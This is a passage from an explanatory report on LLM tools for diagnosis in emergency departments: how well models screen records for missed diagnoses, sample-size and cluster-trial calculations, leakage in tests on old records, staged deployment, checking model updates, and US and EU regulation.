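| GPT-5 | 12 | 57 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 35 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 29 | 1 | 2 |

For the return visits, the models differed mainly in how readily they reported a missed opportunity. They assigned a higher probability to a record with a missed opportunity than to one without in 65% to 73% of comparisons, and the differences between models could be due to chance. For patients who moved to intensive care, GPT-5 did so in 82% of comparisons and clearly outperformed the others.

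A hospital can also set its own cutoff for the probabilities instead of using the yes-or-no answers. With the best model for each group of patients and a cutoff that still found at least 80% of the missed opportunities, one physician's reviewing time would fall from 24 hours to 12.2. This saving is probably optimistic, because the researchers calculated it on the same records they used to choose the models and cutoffs.

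Agreement with doctors was a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-5 mini agreed with the individual physicians most often but found only 10 of the 39 missed opportunities, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them least often and found 28. Since most of the records contained no missed opportunity, a model that almost never reports one will agree with doctors most of the time.

*Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis using sequential eTriggers*, an earlier preprint from the same project, describes a more selective trigger. Rules first picked out 207 patients who had returned within nine days and been admitted with a condition that needs emergency care. Claude Sonnet 4 then flagged 110 of them. The researchers estimated from a blinded review of 40 cases that 45% of the flagged cases were real missed opportunities and that none of the unflagged cases were.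 Staff rated the usefulness of the model's summaries at 4.1 out of 5 for giving feedback to individual doctors, but 1.4 for improving the department as a whole.

#### What can go wrong with automatic screening

How often a model's flags are correct depends heavily on what share of the test cases contain errors. In *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers*, researchers trained six conventional machine-learning models on records from 124,053 visits. When half of the test cases contained errors, 82 to 100% of the cases the models flagged were real errors. With a realistic share of errors, 0 to 16% were.

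*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes a stricter test of 15 LLMs using pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with an error substituted into it. Models often favoured one answer, yes or no, whichever version they saw, and the same model could favour opposite answers in different languages. They could locate the relevant evidence but not judge it. The experiments covered only wrong statements, whereas a missed dissection usually goes unmentioned.

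An LLM that screens records could miss the same conditions as one that suggests diagnoses. If the same model does both jobs, it may fail to list an unusual dissection and later fail to recognise the miss. The hospital would see few misses because its software can't find them. Using a different model for screening would help, but doctors should still check a random sample of the records in which the model found no miss.

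Like the human reviewers in Kenya, an LLM that sees only the notes could also mistake better documentation for better diagnosis.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes combining these methods. Triggers would find suspicious cases, an LLM would extract the diagnoses from the notes, and SPADE would remove cases whose first symptoms had no plausible link to the later disease. This would leave fewer records for closer review, but it would still not find patients who never returned.

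### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a system reduces serious harm from diagnostic error, which the first section put at about 0.3% of visits. They plan to use a two-sided 5% significance test and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If p₁ is the rate without the system and p₂ the rate with it, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

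n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the system halves serious harm, from 0.3% to 0.15%:

n = 7.84 × (0.002991 + 0.001498) ÷ 0.0015² = about 15,600

The trial would need about 31,000 patients in total, 26 times as many as the Swiss trial analysed. If the system reduces serious harm by a fifth, from 0.3% to 0.24%, the total rises to about 234,000, or 117,000 in each group. The number is so much larger because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups. A fifth is the more realistic target, since even in the optimistic example in the first section, the list prevented only 5 of 30 harms, or a sixth.

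These numbers are right only if the researchers identify serious harm without error. If they find all the real cases but also wrongly count 1% of the other patients, they would observe rates of about 1.30% and 1.15% instead of 0.3% and 0.15%. A trial of a system that halves serious harm would then need about 86,000 patients per group instead of 15,600. The same rate of false positives would have little effect if the outcome were common.

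#### Randomising whole departments

The calculation also assumes that researchers assign each patient separately. This is a problem with a suggestion list, because a doctor who sees "aortic dissection" on one patient's list may remember it when treating the next patient, who is supposed to receive normal care. Hautz and colleagues randomised whole departments, though they did so because each site had to set up the software and train its staff.

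Patients in the same department have the same doctors and scanners, so their results tend to be similar, and each extra patient adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, m is the number of patients per department, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between departments. If departments' rates of serious harm vary around 0.3% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, ρ is 0.001² ÷ (0.003 × 0.997), or about 0.00033. With 2,000 patients per department, even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1.67.

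| Reduction in serious harm | Patients per group, randomised individually | Patients per group, randomised by department | Departments per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 15,600 | 26,000 | 13 |
| A fifth | 117,000 | 196,000 | 98 |

Recruiting more patients at each department helps only up to a point, because a trial also needs enough departments to average out the differences between them. If every department enrolled 25,000 patients, a full year's visits for a mid-sized one, detecting a reduction of a fifth would still take about 44 departments per group. Even unlimited enrollment at each department would lower that only to about 39.

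A trial can avoid most of this problem by having each department alternate between using the system and working without it, as the Swiss trial did. The Swiss researchers calculated that they needed 1,184 patients. By the formula above, a trial that randomised patients individually would have needed about 1,190 to detect the same effect, allowing for the 10% of patients the researchers expected to lose. The drawback is that doctors may remember what they learned from the software after it is switched off.

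#### Making the trial smaller

Researchers could study only patients at higher risk. If serious harm occurred in 1% of the patients enrolled, the trial would need about 4,700 patients per group to detect a halving of that rate. But it would provide little evidence about patients who seem to be at low risk, and some of the most dangerous misses occur among them.

A trial could also measure all diagnostic errors, which are more common than serious harm. At the AHRQ review's error rate of 5.7%, it would need about 5,900 patients per group to detect a one-fifth reduction. Most of those errors do no serious harm, so the system might reduce them without catching any more strokes or torn aortas. A sensible compromise would be to count missed opportunities to diagnose a short list of dangerous conditions, chosen before the trial begins, and to report deaths and disability separately.

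### When the notes give away the answer

Most hospitals will start by testing a system on old records, which is inexpensive but can make the system look much better than it is. The usual reason is leakage, which means the test records contain information that nobody had when the doctor needed the suggestion.

Testing an LLM on notes finished after the diagnosis can overstate how much it would have helped. In an invented example, a doctor sees a man with chest pain at 2 pm, suspects a heart attack and doesn't ask whether the pain is tearing. The doctor orders a CT scan at 4 pm, learns at 5 pm that the man has an aortic dissection, and finishes writing the first assessment at 6 pm. The assessment begins, "Sudden tearing pain radiating to the back, concerning for dissection." An LLM that reads this note will probably list dissection first, and researchers testing it will conclude that it could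 have helped at 2 pm.

After the final diagnosis is removed from a patient's record, the rest of the note may still reflect it. An order for a CT angiogram shows that somebody suspected a dissection or an embolism, even if the result is missing. The patient's list of medical problems may also include a condition that a doctor added after the visit.

The safest approach is to save a copy of the record at each decision point, as the software would have seen it. With old records, researchers can restore earlier versions of a note from the electronic system's log, if the hospital kept them. Otherwise, they can restrict the test to triage notes, vital signs and results that were available at the time. They should also report the system's results separately for patients whom doctors initially misdiagnosed. The doctor's early notes can't contain the correct diagnosis in those cases, which are the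 ones where a suggestion would have been useful.

An LLM may also have seen a published case during training. This is less likely with private hospital records, which is another reason to prefer them to case reports.

### From old records to routine use

A hospital can test a system on old patient records before it affects any patients. If the system seldom lists the conditions that local doctors missed, there is little point in testing it further. A good result justifies more testing, but old records can't show whether doctors would have read the list or acted on it.

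The next test should use records from hospitals that did not help develop the system. Epic's sepsis alert was already in wide use when outside researchers discovered how many cases it missed. Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and how their doctors write notes, so each hospital should check the system locally, even if it works well at several others.

#### Silent running

In a silent test, the system receives live data and produces a list for each patient, but doctors don't see it. This avoids leakage, because the system can use only what is in the record at that moment. It also reveals practical faults, such as a list that arrives after most patients have left or a blood result that never reaches the software. Finally, it measures how often the system lists each dangerous condition for patients who don't have it.

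Silent running takes longer to show how many misses the system could prevent, because 10,000 visits would include only about 30 serious harms. If the system had listed the right condition for 20 of those 30 patients, the rate would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 81%. The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what to do if someone monitoring the test sees that a patient with a suspected dissection is about to go home.

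#### A supervised pilot

A small group of doctors can then use the system with real patients while senior staff watch for problems. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, sets out what researchers should report from early studies of this kind, including how people used the system, how often they disagreed with it, what errors occurred and whether the developers changed the software during the study. A study can follow the guideline even if the system it tests is unsafe.

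A pilot is the right time to fix a system's design. In early use, the system at Penda Health gave too many red warnings, and doctors' use of SHAKED during their shifts declined. A test on old records would not have revealed either problem. But a pilot with a few hundred patients is too small to show that a system prevents serious misses, and having no accidents during the pilot is only weak evidence of safety.

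#### The trial and what follows it

Only a randomised trial can show with much confidence that patients do better because of the system. The trial should record each step from the system's list of suggested diagnoses to the patient's outcome, so that if there is no benefit, the researchers can see where the process failed.

A test result applies only to the version tested, because an update can change a model's performance substantially. In the six-model comparison by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, received the same instructions and records. Among patients who moved to intensive care, the older model found 10 of the 18 missed opportunities and raised 28 false alarms, while the newer one found 4 and raised 11. The newer model answered yes much less often, and a hospital that switched to it without checking might have thought its doctors were missing fewer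 conditions.

Hospitals should keep a fixed set of local cases, including past misses and many patients with nothing serious, and test each update on them before installing it. The new version can also run alongside the old one for a few weeks with its suggestions hidden from doctors. If it lists dissection half as often as the old version, doctors need to know before they start relying on it. Both checks require a contract under which the supplier announces updates and lets the hospital delay them.

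### What regulators require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes tools that read CT scans or electrocardiograms. Doctors must also be able to review the basis for each suggestion themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

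The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version treated software for time-critical decisions as a medical device. The FDA reasoned that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations, because the doctor has too little time to consider other information. Its examples of regulated devices included software that alerts doctors to a possible stroke or sepsis. By that reasoning, a list for a patient with sudden chest pain is harder to exempt than one for a patient with months of vague symptoms.

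The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A hospital that plans to use a suggestion list in emergencies should ask the supplier for evidence of FDA authorisation or a written explanation of why the current guidance doesn't require it.

The European Union regulates most diagnostic software as a medical device, and software that informs diagnostic decisions generally needs approval from an independent body. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI in such devices as high-risk and separately gives AI for triaging emergency patients the same classification. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also monitor the system after it goes on sale.

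The Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can disregard or override that output. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months.

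The Act as adopted applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028, so hospitals should confirm the current date before signing a contract. Neither the American exemption nor the AI Act requires a randomised trial showing that a system reduces missed diagnoses, so a hospital that wants such evidence has to ask for it or help produce it.
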